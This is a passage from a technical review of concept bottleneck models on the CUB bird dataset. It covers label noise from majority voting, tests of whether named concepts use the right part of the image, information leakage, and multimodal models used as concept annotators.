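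At 82% agreement, the labels conflict on about 20 of the 112 attributes in an average photograph. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "no" for every attribute would match about 90% of the class-level labels.

Saralajew and colleagues give three causes. The class-level label still describes parts that can't be seen in a photograph, the vote removes differences within a species, and workers make mistakes. In one photograph, only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker described its body and tail.

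In 64% to 65% of the conflicts, or about 13 of the 20 in an average photograph, the worker had marked an attribute as present but the class-level label was "absent". Unseen parts normally cause the opposite kind of conflict, so most of these 13 must come from the vote or from workers' mistakes.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and not due to unsure workers, since agreement rose so little among the most certain answers. Their argument is convincing about the vote, which discards a minority's answers however certain they are. It is weaker evidence that the workers were accurate, because the participants in CUB-S were often too confident in their answers.

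### How a vote can erase a real feature

The male red-winged blackbird is black with a red shoulder patch, and the female is brown with a heavily streaked breast. In an example with invented counts, the training set has 30 photographs of the species, 20 of males and 10 of females, and the workers answered as follows.

| Attribute | Marked in males | Marked in females | Share of all 30 | Class-level label |
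|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black breast | 19 | 0 | 63% | yes |
| Striped breast | 0 | 9 | 30% | no |

After the vote, all ten females are labelled as having a black breast and no stripes. A model that reports a striped breast for a female is then wrong according to the class-level label, even though the stripes are visible in the photograph. The two sets of labels agree on only 40 of these 60 pairs, even though the workers made at most two mistakes.

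A vote can also erase a feature that every bird of the species has, if people use different words for it. Suppose 30 workers describe one of the red or rufous bellies that Koh and colleagues mention, and 13 choose red, 12 rufous and 5 orange. No colour has a majority, so the species is recorded with no belly colour. Two of these workers picked at random would give the same answer 35% of the time. If red and rufous counted as one colour, they would agree 71% of the time, and the species would be recorded with a reddish belly.

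Merging colours is only a partial solution. Rufous is also close to brown, and brown is close to buff, so somebody has to decide where to stop. Merged colours also wouldn't distinguish species that differ only in shade.

Body parts have uncertain boundaries too. *Make an Omelette with Breaking Eggs* (2021) includes two CUB photographs of the same species that look alike but have very different labels. One worker apparently treated the bird as a whole and recorded only its primary colours (blue, rufous, black and white). The other described it part by part. A concept for a blue crown would match only the second set of labels, although both descriptions were reasonable.

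### How well the labels identify the species

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the species from a photograph's 112 instance-level labels alone. They did not use class-level labels for this, because those reveal the species.

The best classifier, a small neural network, named 37.5% of the species correctly. Other types of classifier did slightly worse. Using only the "definitely" labels lowered accuracy considerably, presumably because this discarded nearly half of the information.

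Standard concept bottleneck models are right more than 70% of the time, although they are supposed to use only the same concepts. Some of the difference may be legitimate. A concept value between 0 and 1 can show how yellow a breast is, unlike a yes or no, and a model working from the photograph doesn't have to repeat the worker's mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a rough reference band rather than a ceiling. The 47.4% that Yan and colleagues obtained from CUB's human labels is consistent with this, since they used all 312 attributes.

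The comparison of labels also affects how to interpret a high concept accuracy. A model that reproduced the workers' answers for every photograph would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, whereas the concept predictions of Koh and colleagues' models matched them about 97% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score far above 82% only by identifying the species and predicting its typical features, including those that the photograph doesn't show. This is probably the main reason for the higher scores, but a model that identified the birds' features more accurately than the workers did would also score above 82%.

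### Whether the noise makes the check worthless

If the labels are this unreliable, a recognisable concept may fail to match an attribute because the label is wrong. The comparison still has some value, however. The labels give the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so they must contain a good deal of accurate information about the birds.

Reliability also varies fairly predictably between attributes. Saralajew and colleagues found better agreement on broad, visible features, such as overall colour and size, than on fine details of shape or features of the tail. Agreement was low mostly on attributes that workers often could not see. Collins and colleagues, however, count size among the ambiguous attributes. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* (2019) leaves out the back and tail labels because they are so noisy, keeping 204 of the 278 attributes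 that describe parts. A concept that looks white to people but doesn't correlate with "primary color: white" therefore needs an explanation, while a poor match with a tail shape means much less.

Averaging also removes much of the noise. Most species have about 60 photographs, so the percentage of workers who marked an attribute has a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065,$$

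or 6.5 percentage points. This is accurate enough for the kind of comparison that Leemann and colleagues made between concepts and species percentages. The percentages also preserve what the vote discards. In the blackbird example, "striped breast" stays at 30% instead of falling to zero. But averaging cannot correct errors that people share. If hardly anybody uses the word "buff", a concept for buff plumage will match poorly however many workers answer.

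Even a single unreliable answer can be useful if we know how unreliable it is. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* describes a system that identifies birds by combining computer vision with people's answers about parts and attributes, and allows for errors in both. Suppose that workers say "red belly" for only 60% of birds that have one and for 5% of birds that don't. By Bayes' rule, a "red belly" answer multiplies the odds that the bird has a red belly by 12.

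### Comparing a model with a second person

If several people describe the same photographs, researchers can report how well those people agree, often called a *human ceiling*, next to the model's score. Wah and colleagues did something similar for the positions of body parts. They measured errors in units of the spread between workers' clicks. On this scale, an average worker's error was 1 and their part detector's was 2.47.

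In *ABACUS* (2026), a benchmark for programs that edit images, two people counted the objects in 600 edited images and agreed on 92% of them, while an automatic counter agreed with people on 82%. On the hard images, these figures fell to 85% and 76%. Because people also found these images harder, the counter's drop doesn't show that it has a particular weakness on them. A bird study could likewise compare the model's agreement with people to the agreement between two people for each attribute. A model that matches people on 70% of wing patterns is doing well if two people match on 72%, but badly if they match on 95%.

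However, a model can agree with a worker more often than two workers agree with each other, so agreement between workers is not an upper limit on the model's score. If each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, two workers will agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, but a model that is always right will agree with either of them 80% of the time. The majority answer of five such workers would be right 94% of the time, so it is a better standard than any one worker's answer.

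The people whose answers set the ceiling should also be different from those whose answers are used to score the model. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, using the first group's answers to estimate the best score any model could reach and the second group's for scoring. If a classifier clearly beats the estimate, the rule is to suspect that the ceiling is too low, the test answers have leaked or the two scores are not comparable, rather than to conclude that the classifier is better than people. CUB's own attribute labels do not allow such a split, and CUB-S has several participants for only some of its photographs, so a human ceiling for bird attributes would need new annotations.

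## Whether a concept with the right name uses the right part of the image

A concept called "striped wing" can agree with the labels for every species even if the model computes it from the bird's head. With class-level labels, a model only has to recognise the species to fill in all 112 concepts. Let $p(s \mid x)$ be the probability that photograph $x$ shows species $s$, and let $c_{s,a}$ be that species' label for attribute $a$. The model could then compute every concept as

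$$\hat c_a(x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, c_{s,a}.$$

Suppose the head makes it 95% likely that the bird belongs to a species with the label "striped wing", and 5% likely that it belongs to a similar species without that label. The value for "striped wing" is then 0.95, even if a leaf hides the wing.

A network need not contain this exact sum, but nothing in the training discourages an equivalent shortcut. Comparing species averages, as Leemann and colleagues did, cannot reveal the shortcut either, because the averages would be correct even if the network used it. A concept is *grounded* if its value depends on the part its name refers to. To test this, researchers have to trace the value back to the photograph, or change the photograph and see whether the value changes.

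### Heat maps of named concepts

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced concept values back to individual pixels. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, turns a meaningless starting picture (here, random noise) into the photograph in small steps and adds up how strongly the concept value responds to each pixel along the way. This produces a *saliency map*, a heat map of the pixels that affected the concept value.

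For "wing pattern", the average of separate saliency maps for solid, spotted and striped wings covered the whole bird in both a joint and an independent model. For "leg color", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. Both models had predicted these concepts correctly, so wrong predictions do not explain the maps.

These are only a handful of examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottleneck models. A map that covers the whole bird may mean the concept depends on the whole bird, or only that the method is imprecise.

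A map can also look right by accident. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* found that concepts with similar values often had similar maps. In one photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head all had similar values and similar maps. If the map for "striped breast" happened to cover the breast, somebody who saw only that map would think the concept used the right part of the image, although the same pixels had also produced the value for the bill.

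### Scoring the location

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the examples with a measurement. For each concept $c$ and each photograph $x$ that has it, they made a heat map and centred a box of 90 by 90 pixels, $r_c(x)$, on its highest point. The concept passes if the box contains the part's annotated location, $r_c^{gt}(x)$. The *concept trustworthiness score* is the share of passes, averaged over all $C$ concepts that describe a body part:

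$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c}\mathbb{1}\big[r_c^{gt}(x) \subseteq r_c(x)\big],$$

where $I_c$ is the set of photographs with concept $c$. To make the results comparable, the researchers cropped the photographs to the bird and resized them.

They tested four existing kinds of concept model on eight image networks. Five were convolutional networks, which build up features from neighbouring pixels, and three were vision transformers, which exchange information between all parts of the picture.

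| Model | Convolutional networks (%) | Vision transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.9–26.2 | 11.7–13.7 |
| Concepts rounded to yes or no | 20.6–28.1 | 10.4–15.8 |
| Concepts from GPT-3 and CLIP | 28.1–32.3 | 12.0–18.4 |
| Concepts fitted to a finished network | 34.1–46.4 | 10.7–16.2 |
| Huang and colleagues' own model | 62.8–70.5 | 42.4–47.2 |

The standard model's scores are low even compared with chance. If the pictures were 224 pixels across, a common size for such networks, the box would cover 16% of each one. A randomly placed box would then contain a part near the middle about 16% of the time, and the transformer versions did no better.

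Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a step that averages features across the whole picture before predicting the concepts. Their model instead searches the picture for 2,000 learned patterns, each of which has to match one place, and predicts the concepts from the best matches. Further training terms keep the network's internal grid aligned with the photograph, pull concepts about the same part towards the same place, and push concepts about different parts away from each other. The model is trained without annotated part positions. Its species accuracy was slightly higher than the standard model's on every network.

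The comparison slightly favours the new model, because the researchers read its heat maps directly from its pattern matches but had to estimate the other models' maps with a separate tool, Grad-CAM++. Some of the other models' apparent failures may therefore come from errors in those estimates. Deleting parts of the photograph avoids this problem. When the researchers removed the head from one photograph, a standard model's probability for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. When they removed the relevant parts across the dataset, the new model's concept accuracy fell considerably, as it should if its concepts depend on those parts.

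Among the older kinds of model, post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which fit concepts to a finished network, scored best on convolutional networks. They learn each concept by separating roughly a hundred photographs that show it from others that don't. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, checked the concepts that contributed most to such a model's decisions. Many were absent from the photograph. When one was present, the heat map often covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part. The researchers think natural correlations between concepts are one cause. If most birds with a black crown also have a black nape, the model will learn both from photographs chosen for the crown.

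### Birds with one feature changed

A model that infers concepts from the species should fail on a bird with one unusual feature. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) created such birds with an image generator. Their dataset contains 38,400 pictures of CUB species in which one attribute differs from the real bird's, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. It covers 33 species and 32 new attributes in 768 combinations, with 50 pictures of each.

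When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator usually drew an ordinary blue jay. So the researchers generated two pictures together from the same random noise. The first prompt described the altered blue jay, and the second described a bird with a yellow crown, which the generator could draw easily. At each step, the generator predicts which noise to remove. Where the two predictions were similar, the researchers used their average in both pictures. Elsewhere, each picture kept its own prediction. The researchers gradually weakened this link and finally discarded the second picture.

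The researchers then filtered the results. They used only species that an existing classifier recognised in every generated test picture, and made 500 pictures of each combination. A model that answers questions about images checked each picture for the new attribute, and the researchers kept the 50 pictures on which it was most confident. People then inspected 40 pictures for each attribute, and the researchers dropped the unreliable attributes. Some of the remaining pictures may still be wrong, but people who labelled them chose the intended attribute 94.0% of the time.

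Seventeen of the new attributes are among the 112 that concept bottleneck models normally use. The table shows how often each model predicted the new attribute, which was visible, and the original one, which was no longer visible.

| Model and training labels | New attribute reported (%) | Removed attribute reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, class-level | 40.8 | 48.4 |
| Joint, class-level | 34.3 | 46.0 |
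| Concept embedding model, class-level | 45.7 | 12.8 |
| Independent, instance-level | 32.8 | 26.4 |
| Joint, instance-level | 27.1 | 32.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 |

Every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which Bader and colleagues note is worse than a coin toss. A model that answers "no" to most questions will also score below 50%, whether or not its concepts are grounded, so comparing the columns is more informative. Both standard models with class-level labels reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one, as we would expect if they were filling in the species' usual features. On ordinary CUB photographs, the same two models had concept accuracies of about 97%.

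The concept embedding model did respond to the change, predicting the new attribute much more often than the old one. But its concept accuracy on CUB was only 81.3%, so it may not be typical of such models. The models with instance-level labels predicted fewer missing attributes than those with class-level labels, but also fewer visible ones.

CLIP and similar models had to choose one attribute from each group. They picked the new one 39% to 47% of the time, far above chance (9.3%). They also picked the original attribute two to three times as often as chance. CLIP tends to apply a bird's main colour to all its parts, which could explain some of these errors.

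### How much the concept values reveal about the species

A concept value can also carry information about the species beyond what its name expresses, which researchers call *leakage*. Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated this with knee X-rays by training models to predict the severity of arthritis from a single medical concept at a time. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, whereas predictions from the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models' concept values must therefore have contained other information about severity. The independent models, whose concepts were never trained on severity, had errors similar to those from the true values.

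Saralajew and colleagues looked for leakage in bird models by training a linear probe to predict the species from each finished model's concept values. If the model is more accurate than the probe, it may be using information that the concept values don't show.

| Model and training labels | Model's species accuracy (%) | Probe on concept values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 |
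| Joint bottleneck, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Concept embedding model, instance-level | 67.5 | 52.2 |
| Joint bottleneck, instance-level | 58.2 | 57.2 |

The information missing from the concept embedding model's concept values was in the 16 numbers behind each value. With instance-level labels, a probe on those numbers reached 68.6%, about the same as the model. A user who reads only the concept values therefore misses some of the information behind the decision. The smaller gaps for the joint bottleneck are harder to interpret, because its classifier was trained together with its concepts, while the probe was trained afterwards.

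Rounding the values to yes or no is a common way to limit leakage. With class-level labels, rounding lowered the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the 112 yes-or-no answers mostly reproduce a species' official list. The concept embedding model's answers differed from the nearest species' list on an average of 3.9 concepts, while a worker's answers conflict with the list on about 20.

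To find out where this information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each concept could depend on. Their model computes a concept's value separately for many small patches and keeps the highest, so no concept value can depend on anything outside a single patch. They trained versions with different patch sizes on the concept labels alone, using pictures 224 pixels across, and measured how well a probe could recover the species.

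| Area available to each concept | Concept accuracy (%) | Probe's species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

With patches of 33 pixels, the concept values identify the species about as well as the workers' own labels do (37.5%), so most of the extra information in the unrestricted model must come from elsewhere in the picture. Some of that information may be legitimate, since a small patch can fail to show a wing's shape or a pattern of stripes, and concept accuracy fell as well. The researchers also note that changing the network may alter more than the patch size, and they treat the results as evidence of where the information enters, not as an exact breakdown.

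Training the 33-pixel model to predict the species as well made its concept values better at separating species (the probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%) but worse at matching their names (concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%).

### The head as a substitute for other parts

A concept restricted to a small patch can still use the wrong one. In the 33-pixel model, Saralajew and colleagues could see exactly which patch produced each value without a saliency method. They counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the part's annotated position. The table gives the share that passed.

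| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model used the head for many concepts about other parts. Training rewards whichever patch best predicts the label. The species determines every class-level label, so that patch is often the one that best identifies the species. With instance-level labels, a striped breast is marked in some photographs of a species and not in others, so the breast itself becomes more useful for predicting the label. This supports the warning in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) that, without tests on instance-level concepts, people may wrongly assume that concept bottleneck models cannot use the right features.

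Instance-level labels did not come close to solving the problem. In a stricter test, the researchers took concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a yellow breast and a yellow throat, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other one. The model passed 57% of the time with instance-level labels and 52% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%. Both tests exclude photographs in which the model failed to predict the concept, predicted one that was absent, or could not have used the part because it was hidden.

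Standard concept models have no such patches, so Saralajew and colleagues tested them by blurring the part that a concept names and measuring how far the concept's value fell. The concept embedding model's values, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, fell by an average of 0.034. Blurring an unrelated part lowered them by almost as much, only 0.003 less. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the decision depended on the blurred area even though the concept values barely changed.

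When a probability is close to 1, a small fall can mean that the evidence has become much weaker. If the score behind it drops from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. This could explain why the overall fall was small, but not why blurring the right part had almost the same effect as blurring the wrong one. Saralajew and colleagues also cite two earlier removal tests with similar results. In one, hiding either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. In the other, concepts in models without human labels kept 87% to 90% of their value after the researchers deleted the region named in each concept.

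The 33-pixel model's values fell by 0.437, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of this fall came from concepts about the head, whose values fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, compared with 0.135 for concepts about other parts. The two models use different scales, networks and cropping methods, so 0.437 and 0.034 are not directly comparable. The researchers tested only whether the values depend on the evidence a user would check before correcting them, and did not test corrections by users.

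### Assigning each concept to a part

One remedy is to build the model so that a wing concept can use only the wing. Ramachandram (2026) does this in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*. The model divides the photograph into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, describes each patch using an existing vision transformer, DINOv3, and forms one weighted average of the patches for each of twelve body parts. A fixed table assigns 293 of CUB's 312 attributes to these parts, so "black wing" can be computed only from the wing's average. The other 19 attributes describe size and overall shape and use the whole bird.

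This design alone did not put the concepts in the right place, because the average called "wing" could still weight patches outside the wing. Ramachandram therefore added a training penalty for the distance between each average's centre and the part's annotated position. The next table shows how many photographs needed annotated positions. A part counts as found if the patch with the greatest weight is within one patch of the part's annotated position.

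| Training photographs with part positions | Parts found (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 86.4 |
| 27 | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| 539 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| 5,394 | 70.4 | 88.9 |

Twenty-seven photographs were enough for most of the improvement. Species accuracy changed too little to show whether the concepts were in the right place. In one photograph that Ramachandram shows in detail, the version without part positions located the beak and eye roughly correctly, but it spread the weight for the wing over most of the body and put much of the weight for the tail and belly near the head.

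Even a correctly placed concept may depend on other parts of the bird. A vision transformer exchanges information between patches, so its description of a wing patch can also reflect the head. Ramachandram's fixed table limits which of the twelve averages a wing concept can use, but pixels from the beak can still affect those averages. The table therefore does not guarantee that a wing concept cannot use the beak, although Ramachandram presents it as doing so. By contrast, Saralajew and colleagues use patches that exclude the rest of the picture entirely.

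Locating parts more accurately did not prevent leakage either. A joint version found 70.8% of the parts and named the species correctly in 89.0% of photographs, compared with 64.2% and 77.1% for a sequential version. When Ramachandram corrupted half of the concepts at random, the sequential version lost nearly all its accuracy, but the joint version was barely affected. The joint version's concept values evidently contained a good deal of information about the species beyond what the concepts' names describe.

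A concept can use the right part of the image and still be counted as wrong. In a photograph of a lazuli bunting, the model predicted with certainty that the forehead, crown, nape, throat and back were blue, and its weights were on the bird's blue plumage. CUB's labels give those parts another colour, so the comparison counts all five concepts as wrong. Ramachandram attributes this to the labels or the choice of colour words. A person looking at the bird would presumably also call those parts blue.

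It can be hard to tell whether the model or the label is wrong. For a Baltimore oriole, the model reported a black crown and black upperparts, which didn't match the labels. Ramachandram calls this a mistake in the model's colour prediction, but also describes the plumage there as black, so the label may again be wrong. These are individual photographs chosen as illustrations, and nobody has counted how often such mismatches occur. They do show that a grounded concept can differ from the labels, just as "striped wing" can match the labels while depending on the head.

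### Whether leakage is always harmful

Some researchers think that concept models should be allowed to leak. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from the fact that most concept sets are *incomplete*, meaning that even a perfect description using the concepts would not determine the class. For example, CUB's attributes barely distinguish California gulls from western gulls. In an experiment on CUB that varied the number of concepts, missing concepts did the most harm to models designed to limit leakage, such as independent models.

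*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that more supervision from concept labels is generally not enough to prevent leakage when the concept set is incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when users correct its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes encouraging this by training the model to predict the right class after every concept has been corrected. A user cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning from its concepts, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is true of any model with an incomplete set of concepts, leaky or not. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be useful, provided researchers establish where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

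This is a reasonable defence of models that need more information than their concepts contain. It doesn't help with concepts that use the wrong part, because leakage and grounding are different properties. Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage about the class as

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of concept $i$, $C_i$ is its true label and $Y$ is the species. If a model reproduced the class-level labels for "striped wing" perfectly from the head, the two sides would be equal. By this definition there would be no leakage, and the concept would still mislead anyone who checked the wing. The paper judges interpretability by measures such as concept accuracy and the effect of corrections, and concept accuracy would be perfect here too.

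Researchers also disagree about whether benign leakage is safe when users make corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) studies models that use a separate set of unnamed numbers alongside the named concepts. It shows that corrections can do harm even when the leakage meets two proposed criteria for being benign, sufficiency and localisation. Localisation here presumably means where the model stores the extra information, not a place on the bird.

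Correcting only some of a model's concepts can turn a right prediction into a wrong one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model predicts species A whenever its value for "black crown" is at least as high as its value for "black throat", and species B otherwise. A bird of species A has both features, but the model gives each a value of 0.2. The values are equal, so the model still predicts A. If a user correctly changes only the throat value to 1, the prediction switches to B, and it returns to A only when the user corrects the crown as well. Training on fully corrected concepts would not reveal this fault.

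## Multimodal models in place of human annotators

All the checks described so far need people at some point, to name a concept, label a photograph or mark a body part. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly given this work to multimodal models, which take images as well as text and reply in text. The models label photographs using a given list of concepts, name concepts that a classifier has learned, and describe what CUB's attributes leave out, such as actions. Some human check usually remains, but it is often small or indirect.

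### Labelling photographs with given concepts

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared CUB's labels for the usual 112 attributes with labels from three models, Grounding DINO, LLaVA and CLIP. Grounding DINO is an object detector that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes, and LLaVA answers questions about images. CLIP outputs numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, so the researchers trained a simple classifier for each concept to convert them. They repeated the comparison on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured objects.

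In the table, precision is the share of a model's "yes" labels that match the dataset's labels, and recall is the share of the dataset's "yes" labels that the model found.

| Model | CUB precision | CUB recall | Shapes3D precision | Shapes3D recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Debole and colleagues call the datasets' labels expert annotations, although CUB's came from workers who were not birding experts. Grounding DINO and LLaVA seem to match these labels well. But each question to LLaVA began by naming the species, so it could have answered from what it had learned about that species without using the photograph. If the comparison used class-level labels, as most work with these 112 attributes does, such answers would often have counted as correct.

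Grounding DINO may also have had an advantage on the bird photographs. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the concept model that introduced this use of the detector assigns concepts to species beforehand and searches for each concept only in photographs of its assigned species. If Debole and colleagues kept this step and took the assignments from CUB's labels, most wrong "yes" labels would have been impossible. That would help explain why the detector was right about 97% of the features it reported in birds but only 18% of those it reported in simple coloured objects. Debole and colleagues suggest another reason, that synthetic pictures are unlike the ones these models learned from.

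They also trained concept bottleneck models on the labels. On CUB, replacing the human labels with LLaVA's hardly changed the score for identifying species (0.66 against 0.69), but the score for predicting the human concept labels fell from 0.91 to 0.43. They describe the second score as an area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5, so they may have scaled it differently.

De Santis and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 293 of CUB's 312 attributes, with 25 photographs for each. Its answers matched those of CUB's workers 65.9% of the time when it was given only the attribute's name and all 25 photographs in one grid. Adding a grid of 25 photographs that showed the attribute raised the match to 69.5%, and asking about one photograph at a time raised it to 74.0%.

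How good 74.0% agreement is depends on how many of the photographs showed the attribute. The researchers describe the photographs as randomly selected, but probably far more than one in ten showed it. In a related test, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "yes" for 19.8% of ordinary photographs without the attribute. At that rate, it would have scored over 72% on a one-in-ten sample even if it had missed every bird with the attribute, so a score of 74.0% would mean it missed most of them. If half of the photographs showed the attribute, guessing would score 50%, and 74.0% would be about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. CUB has no second worker's answers to compare this with, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from GPT-4.1's errors.

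### Naming learned concepts

De Santis and colleagues (not the team behind the 72-person study of 2025) used GPT-4.1 to build a classifier called Mechanistic CBM. Its concepts come from an ordinary network that has already learned to identify birds. The network describes each photograph with 512 numbers, and a single number often reflects several unrelated features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites these numbers so that, ideally, each new number stands for one feature.

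If $a$ is the network's list of numbers for a photograph, the autoencoder computes a new list $h$ and then tries to reconstruct $a$ from it:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b_D.$$

The tables of weights $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1,$$

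averaged over the photographs. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous values in $h$, so most of them become 0.

Suppose a network used only two numbers, and that a black eye mask added $(2, 1)$ to them and a white wingbar added $(1, -1)$. A bird with both would have $(3, 0)$, and neither number would stand for a feature. An autoencoder that learned the directions $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ would encode that bird as $(1, 1)$, and a bird with only the mask as $(1, 0)$. The penalty favours such directions because most birds then need few non-zero values.

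On CUB, an average of only 7.7 of the autoencoder's 512 values were active in each photograph. The researchers removed the values that were rarely active and had little effect on the species predictions. For each remaining value, they gave GPT-4.1 ten photographs that activated it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that did not activate it. GPT-4.1 wrote a short name for the difference and was not allowed to use species names. Merging names with nearly the same meaning left 278 concepts.

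GPT-4.1 then labelled up to 1,000 photographs for each concept as showing it or not, and the researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on these labels. Naming and labelling cost about USD 0.16 per concept, or roughly USD 45 for all 278. The bottleneck model correctly named 73.7% of the birds when about five concepts, on average, accounted for 95% of the evidence for or against a species, compared with 76.7% for the original network.

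Its explanations are easy to read. For a great grey shrike, the largest contributions came from "black mask across eyes", "gray body with white underparts" and "white wingbars on gray wings". These are much closer to a field guide than the body parts people named on heat maps in 2018. But the only people who checked them were the researchers, who looked through the top photographs for a random selection of the autoencoder's values. They found most of these values interpretable when the autoencoder did well on their other measures, but note that this cannot be guaranteed.

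The second round of labelling is a sensible precaution, because De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a guess about what the autoencoder's value responds to. The final model learns from labels for the name instead of copying the value. To check that GPT-4.1 followed the name, they replaced five of the 25 reference photographs with ones showing a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of photographs with that other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test used only one such photograph for each of 293 concepts, so the result is also compatible with an effect of up to about eight percentage points.

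GPT-4.1 wrote the concept names and also supplied the labels. De Santis and colleagues used its labels again as the standard when they measured how well the classifier predicted its concepts on new photographs. The classifier scored 90.0%, where guessing gives 50%. They say this shows that the concepts are consistent and learnable, not that the classifier has learned what the names mean.

Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, lowered this score to 74.5% and left only 195 concepts, because more of the names were nearly the same. Species accuracy, averaged over several limits on the number of concepts per decision, was still 74.0%, compared with 74.2% with GPT-4.1. As in the study by Debole and colleagues, the drop in concept quality was hardly visible in the species predictions.

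Concept names can also reflect how the images were displayed. In a parallel experiment on skin lesions, some concept names for ordinary moles referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gave too much weight to slight distortions caused by the highlighting.

### Why two models agreeing is weaker evidence

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptScope*, compared concept names from two multimodal models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's numbers for ImageNet, not CUB, and kept 3,103 of its 32,768 values as concepts. For each concept, they gave GPT-4o the five photographs with the highest values, with everything outside the relevant region blacked out, and asked it to name what the photographs shared in two or three words. They gave LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA, the same task and instructions.

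Choi and colleagues compared the names by turning them into lists of numbers with two text models and calculating the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical names. It averaged 0.754 with CLIP's text model and 0.862 with OpenAI's. They regard this as strong agreement, but their examples suggest that the agreement is weaker.

| GPT-4o's name | LLaVA-NeXT's name | Similarity (OpenAI) | Similarity (CLIP) |
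|---|---|---|---|
| knitted fringe | textured | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| convertible cars | vehicles | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| red rooster | rooster | 0.93 | 0.81 |

By both measures, the average pair was slightly less similar than "vehicles" and "convertible cars". By OpenAI's measure, "textured" and "knitted fringe" were only about one standard deviation below average, so perhaps one pair in six or seven was no more similar than those two. The averages would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between names for two unrelated concepts.

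Even perfect agreement among the models would be weaker evidence than agreement among people, partly because the models did not learn independently. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *BIOCAP* that LLaVA's training relied on image descriptions and other text generated by GPT-4. LLaVA-NeXT may therefore have inherited some of the GPT models' tendencies and mistakes.

When two models make the same mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is less reliable. Suppose two models judge whether a name fits some photographs, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and 94% of the answers they agree on are right. If the second model instead copies the first model's answer half of the time, they agree 84% of the time, but only 86% of those answers are right.

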